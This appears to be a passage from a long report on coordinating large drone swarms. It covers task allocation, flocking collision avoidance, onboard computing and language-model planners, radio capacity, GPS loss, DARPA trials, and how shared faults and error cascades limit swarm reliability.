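Auctioning deliveries before take-off fails when drones can communicate only with those nearby, because separate groups claim the same deliveries and neglect others. Repeating the auction in flight helped, but made the assignments unstable. In a typical run, deliveries were reassigned 660 times, compared with 19 under Liu and Zhang's method, which discourages drones from bidding for deliveries far from their own area and doesn't let them abandon one they have nearly reached. Their method also needed about 55 messages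 per completed delivery, fewer than half as many as the repeated auction.

Fixed territories, which required no bidding, did about as well as the repeated auction. The most ambitious method did worst. It made 90% of deliveries when all drones were in contact but only 25% at short radio range, because it relied on every drone having the same information. Fixed territories may therefore be safer than that method for a supervisor who expects poor radio links. Real drones would probably do worse than all these figures, since the simulation left out batteries and breakdowns, and every drone knew all the initial jobs.

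Complex planning may not be worth the effort for small teams either. *TriSAR* (2026), a paper on disaster-response drones, says it is unclear whether an elaborate search for the best task allocation measurably helps small teams.

An auction can also include the supervisor. Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended the bundle algorithm so that one participant can bid on behalf of another. A supervisor who wants a particular drone to check a gully could place a bid for it, and the other drones would adjust their task lists accordingly. So far this has worked in simulation.

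### Flocking rules and nearby neighbours

Drones with separate destinations still cross each other's paths. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs that might collide, and 500 form 124,750, about 25 times as many. A modern computer can easily check that many distances. Collecting fresh positions from every drone in one place is harder, and planning all the paths together is another NP-hard problem. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues wrote that the largest group they knew of with central path planning in flight had 20 miniature drones. Those drones flew indoors and relied on a motion-capture system for their positions.

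A drone only needs to avoid the drones near it. If each drone checks only its ten nearest neighbours, 500 drones make 5,000 checks in total, and each drone still makes ten however large the swarm becomes.

Balázs and colleagues built on this idea with rules adapted from models of flocking animals. Each drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination several times a second, and uses its neighbours' messages to calculate its own next velocity:

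velocity = self-drive + repulsion + friction

A drone's self-drive is its preferred velocity, which points towards its destination. Before accepting this velocity, the drone checks whether any neighbour is on a collision course and approaching too fast for the drone to brake safely. If so, it handles the most urgent conflict first, choosing the velocity that avoids the neighbour and keeps as much of its intended progress as possible without speeding up.

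Repulsion pushes drones apart when they come within a set distance, and the push grows stronger as they get closer. The push is at a slight angle, so two drones meeting head-on slide past each other instead of backing away. Friction brings a drone's velocity closer to that of a neighbour in its way, which stops a crowd from swinging back and forth. Drones heading for the same spot form a queue.

In simulations of 100 drones crossing a 275-metre square at up to 8 metres a second, drones came dangerously close to each other about 2,500 times less often when they followed these rules than when they ignored each other. The traffic was very dense, with an average spacing of 27.5 metres, barely more than the 26.6 metres that two drones flying straight at each other needed to stop.

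When the rules controlled 5,000 drones instead of 100 at the same density, each drone made almost exactly the same progress and needed no extra computing power. However, the total number of dangerous approaches rose about 270-fold, so the average drone had more than five times as many. Wider spacing would reduce the danger but slow traffic.

Local rules do not guarantee the shortest route or a collision-free flight, and they make arrival times unreliable. They also depend on every drone following them, broadcasting its position and being able to hover, but small winged drones usually cannot hover.

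The number of drones in outdoor swarm experiments grew roughly tenfold between 2014 and 2023. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) describes ten drones flying together without a central computer. By 2018 the record for a decentralised flock of quadrotors was 30, according to *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018), and Balázs and colleagues reached 52 in 2020. In their 2023 experiment, 100 drones flew to separate destinations within a circle with a radius of 125 metres. Flying to separate destinations is harder than flocking because drones that move together rarely cross each other's paths.

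Balázs and colleagues do not count a US military video of about a hundred small winged drones, apparently the Perdix flight, because it gives no details of how the drones coordinated. Their own flight is much better evidence that a hundred drones can avoid each other outdoors without a central computer. But those drones flew in open space, with no buildings to avoid or hikers to find.

### Traffic jams at Fort Campbell

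The traffic jams that overloaded the OFFSET commander on 16 November 2021 happened because a large swarm had too little room. DARPA had kept the launch zone small to make the teams work out how to launch a large swarm. The drones found their positions by GPS, with errors of up to 5 metres, although some of the drones were only 20 centimetres across. If two drones' GPS positions are each off by 5 metres in opposite directions, the drones can be 10 metres closer together than the software calculates.

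Brown and Adams first calculated how many vehicles would fit in the expected launch zone of about 1,500 square metres. The plan was for 240, but there was room for only 206 at the minimum safety distances, which were already a compromise because they allowed drones to stand 2 metres apart. The team ended up with 183 vehicles.

A drone that could not find a clear path had to hover and try again, draining its short-lived battery. To reduce these delays, Brown and Adams simulated 1,600 missions in which 60 drones inspected twelve buildings. They tried different spacings and launched the drones in up to six waves, 90 seconds apart.

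Wider spacing reduced the total time that drones spent blocked, though in most cases going beyond 4 metres added little benefit. Launching in two or three waves usually helped too, but more waves sometimes made the delays worse. With six waves, the last drones took off 7.5 minutes after the first and could meet returning drones over the launch zone. The number of blockages was misleading because it was low in the worst jams, where drones stuck in one long blockage could not get into another.

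In the first hour of the shift on 16 November, the drones recorded 241 blockages of a minute or less, 195 of them under 30 seconds, and very few longer ones. The commander cleared some of the congestion by moving drones to a slightly different height or cancelling their tasks, so the software was not solely responsible for keeping blockages short.

The swarm had 241 of these short blockages within a single hour, and a person spending 30 seconds on each would have needed two hours to deal with them all. One person could command this swarm only because most blocked drones found a way out by themselves.

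Simulations of the same mission produced blockages at similar times and of similar lengths. The comparison covers only one shift, and the simulations did not include an enemy that could force drones to return early. Still, it suggests that a team can find many of its traffic problems in simulation before flying.

### Language models as planners

An auction or a matching program needs jobs specified as precise locations and scores, but people usually describe jobs in sentences. This is why the Pentagon wants its orchestrator to understand plain language. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues, 2026) tests a research system that turns one typed sentence into routes for up to five simulated drones.

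The operator might write that a house in an area could be on fire. A language model at the ground station then examines an older aerial map, marks up to 15 places worth inspecting and shows them to the operator. An ordinary program divides these places among the drones, starting with the farthest and giving each to the drone whose route would stay shortest. During the flight, a smaller AI model checks the camera images for signs of the incident.

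The language model does not plan the routes. In an early version it wrote its own code for this step, but one model changed the scale of the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route, so Sautenkov and colleagues replaced that code with a fixed program. *A Joint LLM and Optimization Agent Solution for Drone Scheduling* (2026) also combines a language model with conventional optimisation. Its system first ranks the parts of a search area, then assigns drones to the most important ones within reach to keep the longest outward flight as short as possible. Both systems still use conventional mathematics for much of the work described earlier.

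Sautenkov and colleagues' drones found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions (96%). Three commercial language models did about equally well. In five of the eleven failures, the language model marked no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but the software did not recognise it.

Extra drones helped less than one might expect. Flight time fell from 505 seconds with one drone to 363 with five, and followed this formula quite closely:

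flight time in seconds = 332 + 174 ÷ number of drones

Most of the fixed 332 seconds is the time every drone needs to fly to the area and back. If the formula held for any number of drones, a swarm could never search more than 1.52 times as fast as a single drone. A different formula without such a limit fits the results for one to five drones equally well, so these results are a weak basis for predictions about a hundred drones. Still, travel time is a convincing reason to expect a limit in any search that starts from one distant base.

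The system also left a lot of checking to the operator. A typical mission returned 37 images, and in the house-fire missions about a third of the reported images did not show the fire. At 15 seconds an image, checking them all would take more than nine minutes, about as long as the whole mission. Sautenkov and colleagues suggest grouping similar images and showing the most likely ones first. They had no human participants, so nobody yet knows how many errors an operator would catch. The simulation left out wind, obstacles and battery limits, and the researchers had tuned the image recognition on the same maps they used for the test.

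Larger simulated teams use a different kind of AI. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates 200 simulated aircraft. A neural network learns by trial and error how each aircraft should move towards its goal, and a conventional controller can simulate many short manoeuvres and carry out the best one. Grosvenor and colleagues do not let a language model steer. They think language models can help people state what they want, but should not make safety-critical decisions.

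The trained network succeeded in only 48% of one set of new simulated missions and 43% of another, where success meant that at least half the team's aircraft reached the target area. In a separate comparison, an improved version raised the success rate from 56% to 70%, but the share of missions with at least one collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. The controller balances the distance between aircraft against other goals, so it can let them pass closer together to make faster progress. Grosvenor and colleagues say the next step is to set a fixed minimum distance and have independent software check it.

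## What the computers, radios and navigation on board allow

To use planning and recognition software, a drone must carry a computer to run it, a radio to share the results and sensors to track its position. This equipment adds weight and uses energy that could otherwise go to flying. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 47 experts brought together by the Computing Community Consortium, an American association of computer scientists, to discuss non-military drones. They found that hardware and ambitions were advancing faster than the software needed to operate large fleets safely. That is probably right for drones in general, but the smallest ones can still carry little computing hardware, which limits the software they can run.

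### Energy for flying and for computing

Suppose a drone with four rotors uses 150 watts to fly and can stay up for 20 minutes. Adding a computer that draws 15 watts raises the total to 165 watts and cuts the flight to just over 18 minutes, a loss of 9%. A small winged drone that cruises on 50 watts would lose 23% of its flight time to the same computer.

A computer's weight can shorten a drone's flight more than its power draw does. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) compares several computers for a small drone. Nvidia's Orin NX weighs about 180 grams with the board it plugs into and draws 25 watts, while a small Intel PC weighs 256 grams without its case and draws more than 40 watts. In the simplest theory of hovering, the power a drone needs grows with its weight to the power of 1.5. If the 150-watt drone weighs 1 kilogram, carrying the Orin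 NX cuts its flight from 20 minutes to 15.6 with the computer off, and to 13.8 with it at full power. With the Intel PC at full power, the flight would last less than 12 minutes.

Asking an AI model an occasional question takes little energy compared with flying. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measures the energy small models use on palm-sized computers. On a Raspberry Pi, an answer took 40 to 212 joules on average, depending on the model and the chip. The example drone uses 212 joules in 1.4 seconds of flight, so one such answer a minute would hardly matter. But a computer that has to recognise objects in every camera image must run all the time.

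A drone's processors slow down when they get too hot. Butler and colleagues warn that the resulting delays can make the drone less stable just when it has the least margin for error. They also find that machine-learning software for recognition and planning rarely has a guaranteed maximum running time.

Short flights also mean a lot of work on the ground for a large group. Keeping 100 drones in the air on 20-minute batteries requires a fresh battery every 12 seconds on average.

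### Small processors since 2015

In 2015, Nvidia's TX1 computer ended the worst shortage of onboard computing power. It was the size of a credit card and cost $299. Nvidia rated it at about 1 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers while using no more than 15 watts. According to RUSI, the Perdix drones of 2016 used it.

The Orin Nano Super, which Nvidia introduced in December 2024, performs 17 trillion operations a second on the same measure, at up to 25 watts. Its successor, the Orin Nano 2, is due in the first half of 2027, and Nvidia (2026) promises the same performance at 15 watts. A drone with 15 watts available for computing will therefore get about 17 times as much computing in 2027 as in 2015, an increase of roughly 28% a year.

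Progress looks much faster in headline figures because manufacturers have changed what they count. Nvidia advertises the Orin Nano Super at 67 trillion operations a second, but that figure is for less precise 8-bit numbers and assumes the chip can skip half the operations because they involve zeros. Without skipping, it is 33 trillion. For Thor, a much larger computer for robots, Nvidia lists 517 trillion to 2,070 trillion operations a second, depending on the number format and whether the chip can skip zeros.

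Thor also draws too much power for a small drone. It can use 130 watts, nearly as much as the example drone needs to fly. A smaller version due in early 2027 has 32 gigabytes of memory and uses 70 watts, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA launches Jetson Thor T3000 and T2000 for humanoid robots*. Even if this version weighed nothing, its power draw would cut the drone's flight to less than 14 minutes.

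Memory has improved less than speed. The TX1 had 4 gigabytes and its successor, the TX2, had 8. The Orin Nano 2 will still have only 8. This limits the size of language models, which have to fit into memory alongside the flight software. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it has learned in training) takes up 4 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 4 bits.

Memory also limits how fast a language model can answer. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the computer has to read nearly the whole model from memory. The Orin Nano Super can read 102 gigabytes a second, which limits the 8-billion-parameter model to at most about 25 tokens a second, and Nvidia measured 19.

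The Orin Nano 2 will read up to 120 gigabytes a second from memory, 18% more than its predecessor, according to Electronic Design's *Mini SOM Brings LLMs to Robots and Drones*. Nvidia promises twice as many tokens a second, but a model limited mainly by memory speed would gain much less. Doubling is more plausible for work that needs many calculations for each number read, such as interpreting an image. Electronic Design also reports that the new computer can run models with tens of billions of parameters, but 16 billion parameters at 4 bits each would fill its entire 8-gigabyte memory.

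### What runs on board

Small drones can already recognise familiar objects quickly, but open-ended questions take longer. The table gives measured speeds for increasingly demanding tasks.

| Task | Model | Computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what a photo shows | AlexNet | TX1 | 258 images a second |
| Find known kinds of object in drone images | LAF-YOLOv10 | Orin Nano | 24 images a second |
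| Find objects described in words | Grounding DINO | Orin Nano Super | 6 images a second |
| Write text | Llama 3.1 8B | Orin Nano Super | 19 tokens a second |
| Answer a question about a photo | SmolVLM-256M | Nvidia Jetson | 2.8 seconds an answer |
| Choose a movement by predicting future images | WorldFly | data-centre processor | 7.8 seconds a step |

*LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector for drone images that used 11.4 watts. It processes more than 20 images a second, which the paper gives as the usual minimum for flying at up to 30 kilometres an hour. At 30 kilometres an hour, the drone moves 34 centimetres between the images the detector processes.

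If a model takes 2.8 seconds to answer a question about a photo, a drone flying at 8 metres a second covers 22 metres before it gets the answer, so the model can't be relied on to avoid trees. Published response times can also leave out part of the delay. *LiteVLA-H* (2026), which tests a small model that steers a drone, notes that its timings exclude delays from the camera and flight controller and the time the aircraft takes to respond.

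Engineers let a slow model choose where the drone should go and a fast, conventional program work out how to get there. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model proposes a destination based on an instruction and camera images. A conventional planner then finds a path around obstacles, and can update its commands more than 200 times a second. To let the model run on a small drone, the system discards three quarters of the image data, keeping the parts most relevant to the instruction. Together with less precise arithmetic and other savings, this made the system 7 to 9 times faster.

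The system completed 92.7% of navigation tasks overall, but only 77% to 78% of those in two public test sets. At the lower rate, if 100 drones each received one instruction, more than 20 would fail to carry it out, and a person or an automated system would have to detect those failures.

Another way to save time is to ask the language model less often. The drone in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* consults it only when the camera finds a new kind of object, then stores the answer. Its recognition software runs about ten times a second. Even so, a model with 8 billion parameters took more than 3.3 seconds to answer each question, so the final system used one with half a billion parameters. The complete software did not fit on an 8-gigabyte Orin Nano.

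Some models still need a computer on the ground. The slowest system in the table, described in *WorldFly* (2026), used 14.6 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and no small drone can carry a computer that runs them. Needing a ground computer is less of a problem for planning before take-off, when a delay of a few seconds does no harm and the link to the ground is probably good.

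During flight, the choice of where to run a model depends on the radio link. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of running the same small model. It took 2.76 seconds on the drone's computer, 0.72 seconds on a server, and 2.09 seconds when the drone processed the image and the server wrote the answer. These figures exclude the time needed to send the data.

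The mobile network recording used for comparison averaged 65 megabits a second at its best and 2.1 at its worst. A 2-megabyte photo would take a quarter of a second to send at the higher rate and nearly 8 seconds at the lower. Processing the photo on the drone is quicker whenever the link carries less than about 8 megabits a second. It is also the only option when there is no link, which happened at times in the recording.

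### Video and position reports

A hundred drones that each send video at 4 megabits a second need 400 megabits a second in total. If each sends only its position, at 2 kilobits a second, they need 0.2 megabits a second. The mobile link that Azimi and colleagues recorded could carry about 16 of the video streams at its best. At its worst it could not carry one, but it still had ten times the capacity needed for all 100 position reports.

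A drone that can recognise objects itself saves much radio capacity. If each of a hundred drones sent one 200-kilobyte picture a minute instead of video, the total would be 2.7 megabits a second. But the supervisor sees only what the software selects, and can't spot a hiker in a picture that the drone didn't send.

Butler and colleagues point out that sensor data can arrive slightly late, but commands can't, especially when drones might collide. A network that carries both must therefore be able to send commands ahead of queued pictures.

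Distance also limits video. RUSI reports that high-definition links can suddenly degrade after a few kilometres, although newer equipment reaches 10 kilometres or more. Another drone or a ground vehicle can relay the signal, but the data must then be transmitted twice.

### How radio capacity falls as the group grows

Passing messages on becomes expensive in a large group. Gupta and Kumar (2000), in *The Capacity of Wireless Networks*, worked out how much data each radio can send when radios share a channel and relay each other's messages. For n radios that can each transmit W bits a second, the amount grows or shrinks in proportion to

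W ÷ √(n log n)

When the group grows from 10 radios to 100, √(n log n) becomes about 4.5 times larger, so each radio keeps 22% of its capacity. The whole network carries 2.2 times as much data, divided among ten times as many radios.

Long-range radios need few relays to deliver a message, but while one transmits, other radios in a large area around its receiver must stay silent. Halving the range shrinks this area to a quarter, so about four times as many pairs can transmit at once. Each message then needs twice as many relays, so the network's capacity about doubles.

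Shorter ranges are therefore better, until some radios lose contact with the rest. For radios scattered at random, the shortest workable range is proportional to √(log n ÷ n). With 100 radios instead of 10 in the same area, the range can fall to only 45% of what it was, so total capacity grows only 2.2 times.

Gupta and Kumar assume that the radios stay still, all have the same range, and send messages to random destinations. They also assume a perfect schedule based on every radio's position and every message, which no real drone group has. Splitting the channel into several smaller ones doesn't change the result. The formula describes how capacity changes in very large networks, so 22% is only a rough guide for groups of 10 and 100.

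Later research shows that the limit depends partly on the technology. Franceschetti, Dousse and colleagues proved in *On the throughput capacity of random wireless networks* that a better choice of relays removes the logarithm, so each radio would keep 32% instead of 22%. *Hierarchical Cooperation Achieves Optimal Capacity Scaling in Ad Hoc Networks* points out that the original result assumes radios that decode one transmission at a time and treat all others as interference. Groups of radios that send and receive jointly could do better in theory, but they would have to coordinate very precisely while flying.

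The limit does not apply to messages between neighbours. They need no relays, and the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as more drones fill the same area. Drones in different parts of the swarm can transmit at the same time, so according to Gupta and Kumar each can keep the same data rate however large the group becomes. Li, Blake and colleagues, in *Capacity of Ad Hoc Wireless Networks*, also find that capacity depends on who sends data to whom. This suits the flocking rules that kept 100 drones apart, because each drone mainly needs messages from those nearby. However, the drones must limit their signal strength, and signals carry further in open sky than among buildings.

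The supervisor's link is the hardest part of the network to enlarge. If every drone sends its data to one receiver on a shared channel, growing from 10 drones to 100 cuts each drone's share from a tenth of the channel to a hundredth, a larger drop than in Gupta and Kumar's network. This limit will affect a supervisor who wants video from every drone, but probably not one who needs only positions and occasional pictures.

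### Losing satellite positioning

Satellite positioning such as GPS gives all the drones their positions on the same map. Without it, a drone can estimate how far it has moved from sensors that measure acceleration and rotation, but small errors build up quickly. If the acceleration reading is too high by a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the estimated position is off by about 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

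Cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can slow this drift by tracking the surroundings. The drone in *OnFly* (2026) used lidar to keep track of its position while following a pedestrian, flying along a corridor and reaching a second-floor platform. Both methods need something to track, so a camera works badly in the dark or over open water, and lidar has little to measure in an empty sky.

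In a group, each drone's position estimate also drifts differently. If two drones' estimates are 10 metres off in opposite directions, a find reported by one is 20 metres out of place on the other's map. In a search, this can leave gaps that both drones record as covered. Drones can reduce the mismatch by measuring the distances between them or by comparing landmarks that several of them have detected. If one drone still has an accurate position, its neighbours can use it as a reference point.

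A lost signal is easy to detect. False satellite signals can be worse because a drone may accept a wrong position and keep flying as if it were correct. Butler and colleagues want drones by 2028 to detect such attacks and switch to a safe response within a tenth of a second. They criticise current designs because engineers assume perfect communication and add security only after developing the software that flies the drone.

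If a drone can't determine its position, it can't reliably stay inside the area its commander approved or fly home when the mission ends.

### Carrying on without the operator

When the link to the operator fails, the drones may still be able to communicate with one another. DARPA's CODE programme tested how much they could do this way. According to DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, the programme aimed to develop software that would let existing aircraft cope with limited radio capacity and interrupted links. DARPA (2019) explains that before CODE, each aircraft needed at least one operator, and an aircraft that lost contact went back to the last mission its operators had programmed.

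GovConWire's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment CODE Phase 2 Flight Tests* reports that in early flights, two real and four virtual aircraft flew together without GPS and adapted when the group lost members. Larger tests at Yuma, Arizona, lasted three weeks and involved up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). GPS and communications were both unavailable for extended periods. A commander gave the aircraft their objectives and supervised them at first. When communications failed, they kept to the purpose of the plan, shared small amounts of data and divided the remaining tasks among themselves. They also responded to simulated threats and targets that appeared without warning.

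In February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four more runs. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed the programme, said the hardest part was working out how the aircraft should continue together in poor conditions. DARPA announced that the aircraft had carried out their objectives even without communications and GPS. It planned to hand the software to the Navy that year.

These trials are good evidence that a small group of drones can continue a mission after losing its operator, but much weaker evidence that a hundred can. DARPA's announcements give no success rates or position errors, and only six of the aircraft were real. The others were virtual, so real gusts could not blow them off course, and they probably didn't compete for radio capacity as real aircraft would. The real aircraft were also stand-ins, with about a tenth of the speed and performance of those the programme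 was intended for.

The trials also measured whether the aircraft could finish their tasks. DARPA's announcements don't address the harder question of whether the aircraft would have recognised that a mission no longer made sense and abandoned it.

### What could improve by 2030

Onboard computing is the limit most likely to ease. If small processors keep improving by 28% a year, a drone at the end of 2030 will get a little more than twice as much computing from 15 watts as the Orin Nano 2 provides in 2027. The 7- to 9-fold gain by Wu and colleagues suggests that more efficient software could add more than that. Answers that take two or three seconds today could well take less than one.

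Flight time may improve too. RUSI expects better batteries and notes that hydrogen fuel cells could increase endurance several times over. But a hovering drone will always need energy to stay up, and every extra gram, including the computer's, will increase the amount it needs.

Radios will also improve, but drones within range of one another will still have to share the same frequencies. Butler and colleagues expect research on sharing radio frequencies in crowded skies to take five to seven years, so it would finish in 2031 at the earliest. Meanwhile, designers can avoid much of the problem by having drones send less data. Better sensors can slow the drift in a drone's estimate of its position when it has no GPS, but only an outside reference, such as a landmark or another drone, can remove it.

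Their report also sets targets for 2028. In controlled conditions, 10 to 50 drones should complete 99% of joint missions without human help. More than 20 drones from different organisations should coordinate despite losing half their messages and all communication for 5 seconds at a time. A drone flying at 8 metres a second travels 40 metres in those 5 seconds, further than the average spacing in the dense flocking simulations. The experts also want a demonstration with 1,000 drones in a realistic mission.

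Some of the experts' target dates look optimistic even by their own estimates. They want software with guaranteed response times on at least three types of commercial drone by 2028, but they expect the underlying research to take three to six years from 2026, which means it would finish between 2029 and 2032. The targets are better read as a request for funding and coordination than as a forecast.

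Progress in large AI models reaches small drones mainly through smaller models derived from them. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, more than 60 times what the Orin Nano 2 has, and hardware will not close that gap by 2030. Developers can still train a small model to imitate a large one, or shrink a large model by removing the parts it needs least. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, says that small and medium models are now as accurate as the largest models of a year ago. Nvidia's announcement gives no test results to support this, and the company sells the computers that run such models. Small models have clearly become more capable, though, so the trend he describes is believable.

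Large models can also help from the ground, by planning before take-off or by examining difficult pictures while the link works.

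## Why reliable drones do not guarantee a reliable swarm

Better batteries, sensors and computers should make each drone less likely to fail. But a swarm can fail even when nearly all its drones work, because one cause can affect many drones at once and drones can pass errors to each other. A larger swarm is more likely to finish its mission after losing some drones, but it is also more likely to contain a drone that does something unacceptable.

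### Spare drones and serious errors

Suppose 100 drones are searching a valley for a missing hiker, and the search succeeds if at least 90 of them work. If each drone works on 95% of missions and the drones fail independently, the search succeeds 98.9% of the time. The swarm is more reliable than any single drone in it because the search can still succeed when up to ten drones fail.

When one drone in a swarm of 100 makes a serious error, such as crashing onto a busy road, the other 99 can't make up for it by searching their patches correctly. If each drone has an independent 0.1% chance of such an error on a mission, the chance that all 100 avoid it is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. That leaves about a 9.5% chance of at least one serious error.

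The table compares three swarm sizes. The second row adds a software fault that stops the whole swarm on 1% of missions.

| | 10 drones | 100 drones | 500 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of the drones work, independent failures only | 91.4% | 98.9% | over 99.99% |
| The same, with a shared fault on 1% of missions | 90.5% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| At least one serious error | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |

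If the operator launched 20 spare drones in addition to the original 100, the search would almost never fall short of 90 working drones, but the chance of a serious error would rise from 9.5% to 11.3%. To keep that chance at 1%, each drone could make a serious error on no more than one mission in 10,000 in a swarm of 100, or one in 50,000 in a swarm of 500.

Even this requirement assumes that the risk per drone stays the same as the swarm grows. In the dense traffic that Balázs and colleagues simulated, the average drone came dangerously close to others more often in a larger group, so the real requirement could be stricter.

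### When one cause disables many drones

Spare drones do not protect a swarm against a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables many drones at once. As a swarm grows, its reliability depends more on what its drones have in common. For 100 drones, the shared fault in the table lowers the success rate by only one percentage point. But with 500 drones, independent failures would spoil fewer than one mission in 100,000, so the shared fault accounts for nearly all the remaining risk.

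Drones in a swarm usually run the same program, so a bug that stops one can stop the rest. They may also all need the same satellite signals, and their cameras may face the same misleading scene. The software that proposed attacking white pickups in the Pentagon's trial would probably have done the same on any drone that carried it.

Having several drones confirm what one of them has found is a weaker safeguard when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the recognition software is wrong about one object in ten. If five drones vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. If all five run the same software and view the object from about the same angle, their errors will tend to coincide, and the error rate could stay close to 10%. The supervisor would then receive five matching reports that are little more reliable than one.

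A shared cause also concentrates errors in fewer missions. If each of 100 drones has an independent 0.1% chance of an error per mission, about one mission in ten goes wrong, nearly always because of a single drone. If one shared bug causes all the errors, only one mission in 1,000 goes wrong, but all 100 drones make the error together. The average number of errors per mission is the same in both cases, but a supervisor who may be able to deal with one stray drone is unlikely to manage 100 at once.

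*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) simulates drones that watch an area. At first, each drone has an independent 1% chance of failing per time step, but later the failures become correlated. The proposed controller estimates which failures tend to occur together and moves the drones accordingly, instead of relying on their starting positions. This can fill gaps in coverage as long as some drones survive, but it can't help if a faulty update grounds them all.

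Designers can reduce what the drones share by mixing sensors, sending drones to view an object from several sides, or installing a new software version on a few drones before the rest. Writing two separate versions of the software would go further, but would nearly double the work of development and testing. Even then, programmers who work from the same specification can make the same mistakes.

### Robots that hold each other back

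Faults can also arise from the way robots react to one another. Engineers have often assumed that swarms are inherently robust because they contain many similar robots and no leader whose loss would stop the rest. Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers asserted this robustness much more often than they supported it with theory or experiments.

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested the assumption with ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether it had a clear view of the beacon, but not the beacon's direction. Robots with a clear view kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view was blocked by others, and this difference moved the group towards the beacon. The method required at least five robots.

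A robot that had lost all power did little harm. The others treated it as an obstacle and left it behind in 387 seconds on average, compared with 328 seconds if it had not slowed them. A robot whose motors alone had failed did much more harm because it kept signalling, so the others kept trying to stay close to it and needed 879 seconds to get away. With two such robots, the group failed to reach the beacon in four of ten runs.

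Bjerknes and Winfield then calculated how reliable larger groups would be. They assumed that each robot fails about once every eight hours and that a group can cope with up to 10% of its robots failing. Larger groups take longer to leave a failed robot behind, because they move more slowly and have further to go. A group of 40 needs about 59 minutes. In that time four or five robots will fail on average, and the group can cope with only four, so its reliability is 50%. If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, a group could grow from 20 robots to 70 and still be 90% reliable.

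These numbers apply to one task, chosen because the robots depend on each other, and are extrapolated from groups of ten. Drones that search separate patches are closer to what Bjerknes and Winfield call parallel work, in which any robot could do the job alone. The warning applies more to drones whose rules make them depend on their neighbours, such as those in a flock or a chain of radio relays.

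Errors can also spread through messages. In *Error Cascades in Collective Behavior*, Gauci, Ortiz and colleagues (2017) set up networks of 10 to 1,001 stationary robots. Each robot calculated how many steps it was from a chosen starting robot by adding one to the lowest number its neighbours reported. Such counts can help a group pass messages along the shortest route.

If a robot reported too high a number, its neighbours usually had a correct, lower one from another robot, and the error disappeared. A number that was too low spread to other robots. Suppose a robot ten steps away briefly reports two steps because of a corrupted message. Some of its neighbours change their count to three, and the robots beyond them change theirs to four. The error spreads because every other robot follows the rule correctly. It can also last longer as it travels, because the robots don't update at the same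 moment. An error that lasts one cycle in the first robot can last two in the next and three in the one after that.

The network of ten robots was stable. With 100, errors spread but the network recovered between them. With 256 and 504 robots, the waves of errors began to overlap, and the network of about 1,000 never settled. In Gauci and colleagues' mathematical model, making each robot's errors rarer does very little to reduce a large network's overall error rate. Changing the rule that amplifies errors would probably help more than buying better robots. Michael Rubenstein, one of the researchers, had worked with a thousand of these robots before. In National Geographic's *A Swarm of a Thousand Cooperative, Self-Organising Robots*, he said that with so many, "even rare things can happen very frequently".

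Shutting down a faulty robot stops it from misleading the others, but it may still be in their way. In *Anticipating Degradation*, O'Keeffe (2025) simulated up to 20 wheeled robots that collected objects while wear and dirt gradually disabled some of them. Robots that the software shut down on the spot sometimes blocked a corridor completely. Detecting wear early and sending the robots back for maintenance worked about as well or better in almost every case. Drones have more room to fly around an obstacle, and a faulty drone can land. But early maintenance works only if a fault develops gradually. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) deals with faults that come and go, and reports that earlier swarm research had no method for detecting and recovering from them.

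Some swarms cope well with losses. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), robots in a search-and-rescue task lost part of their group, and the survivors took over the missing roles and maintained contact between the base and the target. The paper describes these as representative tests, not as a guarantee for the worst case. Balázs and colleagues also successfully flew 100 drones outdoors, but that flight does not show how often such a group would fail.

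### Three thousand missions without a failure

Measuring a low failure rate takes many flights. Suppose a customer wants 95% confidence that a swarm fails on fewer than one mission in 1,000. A swarm with a failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of completing n missions in a row. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that this chance is no more than 5%. That takes 2,995 missions without a failure. If one mission fails, the total rises to about 4,740.

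As a rule of thumb, the number of missions a swarm must fly without a failure to demonstrate a given failure rate is three divided by that rate. For a rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,000 missions, which take about ten months at ten missions a day. With 100 drones on each mission, the test also requires 300,000 individual flights, each with a charged battery.

Counting drone flights instead of missions overstates the evidence that a swarm is reliable. Thirty missions with 100 drones add up to 3,000 drone flights. If no drone fails, and failures are independent, the test supports the claim that a drone fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000. But a shared fault has had only 30 chances to appear, so the test can't rule out one that stops the whole swarm on 9% of missions.

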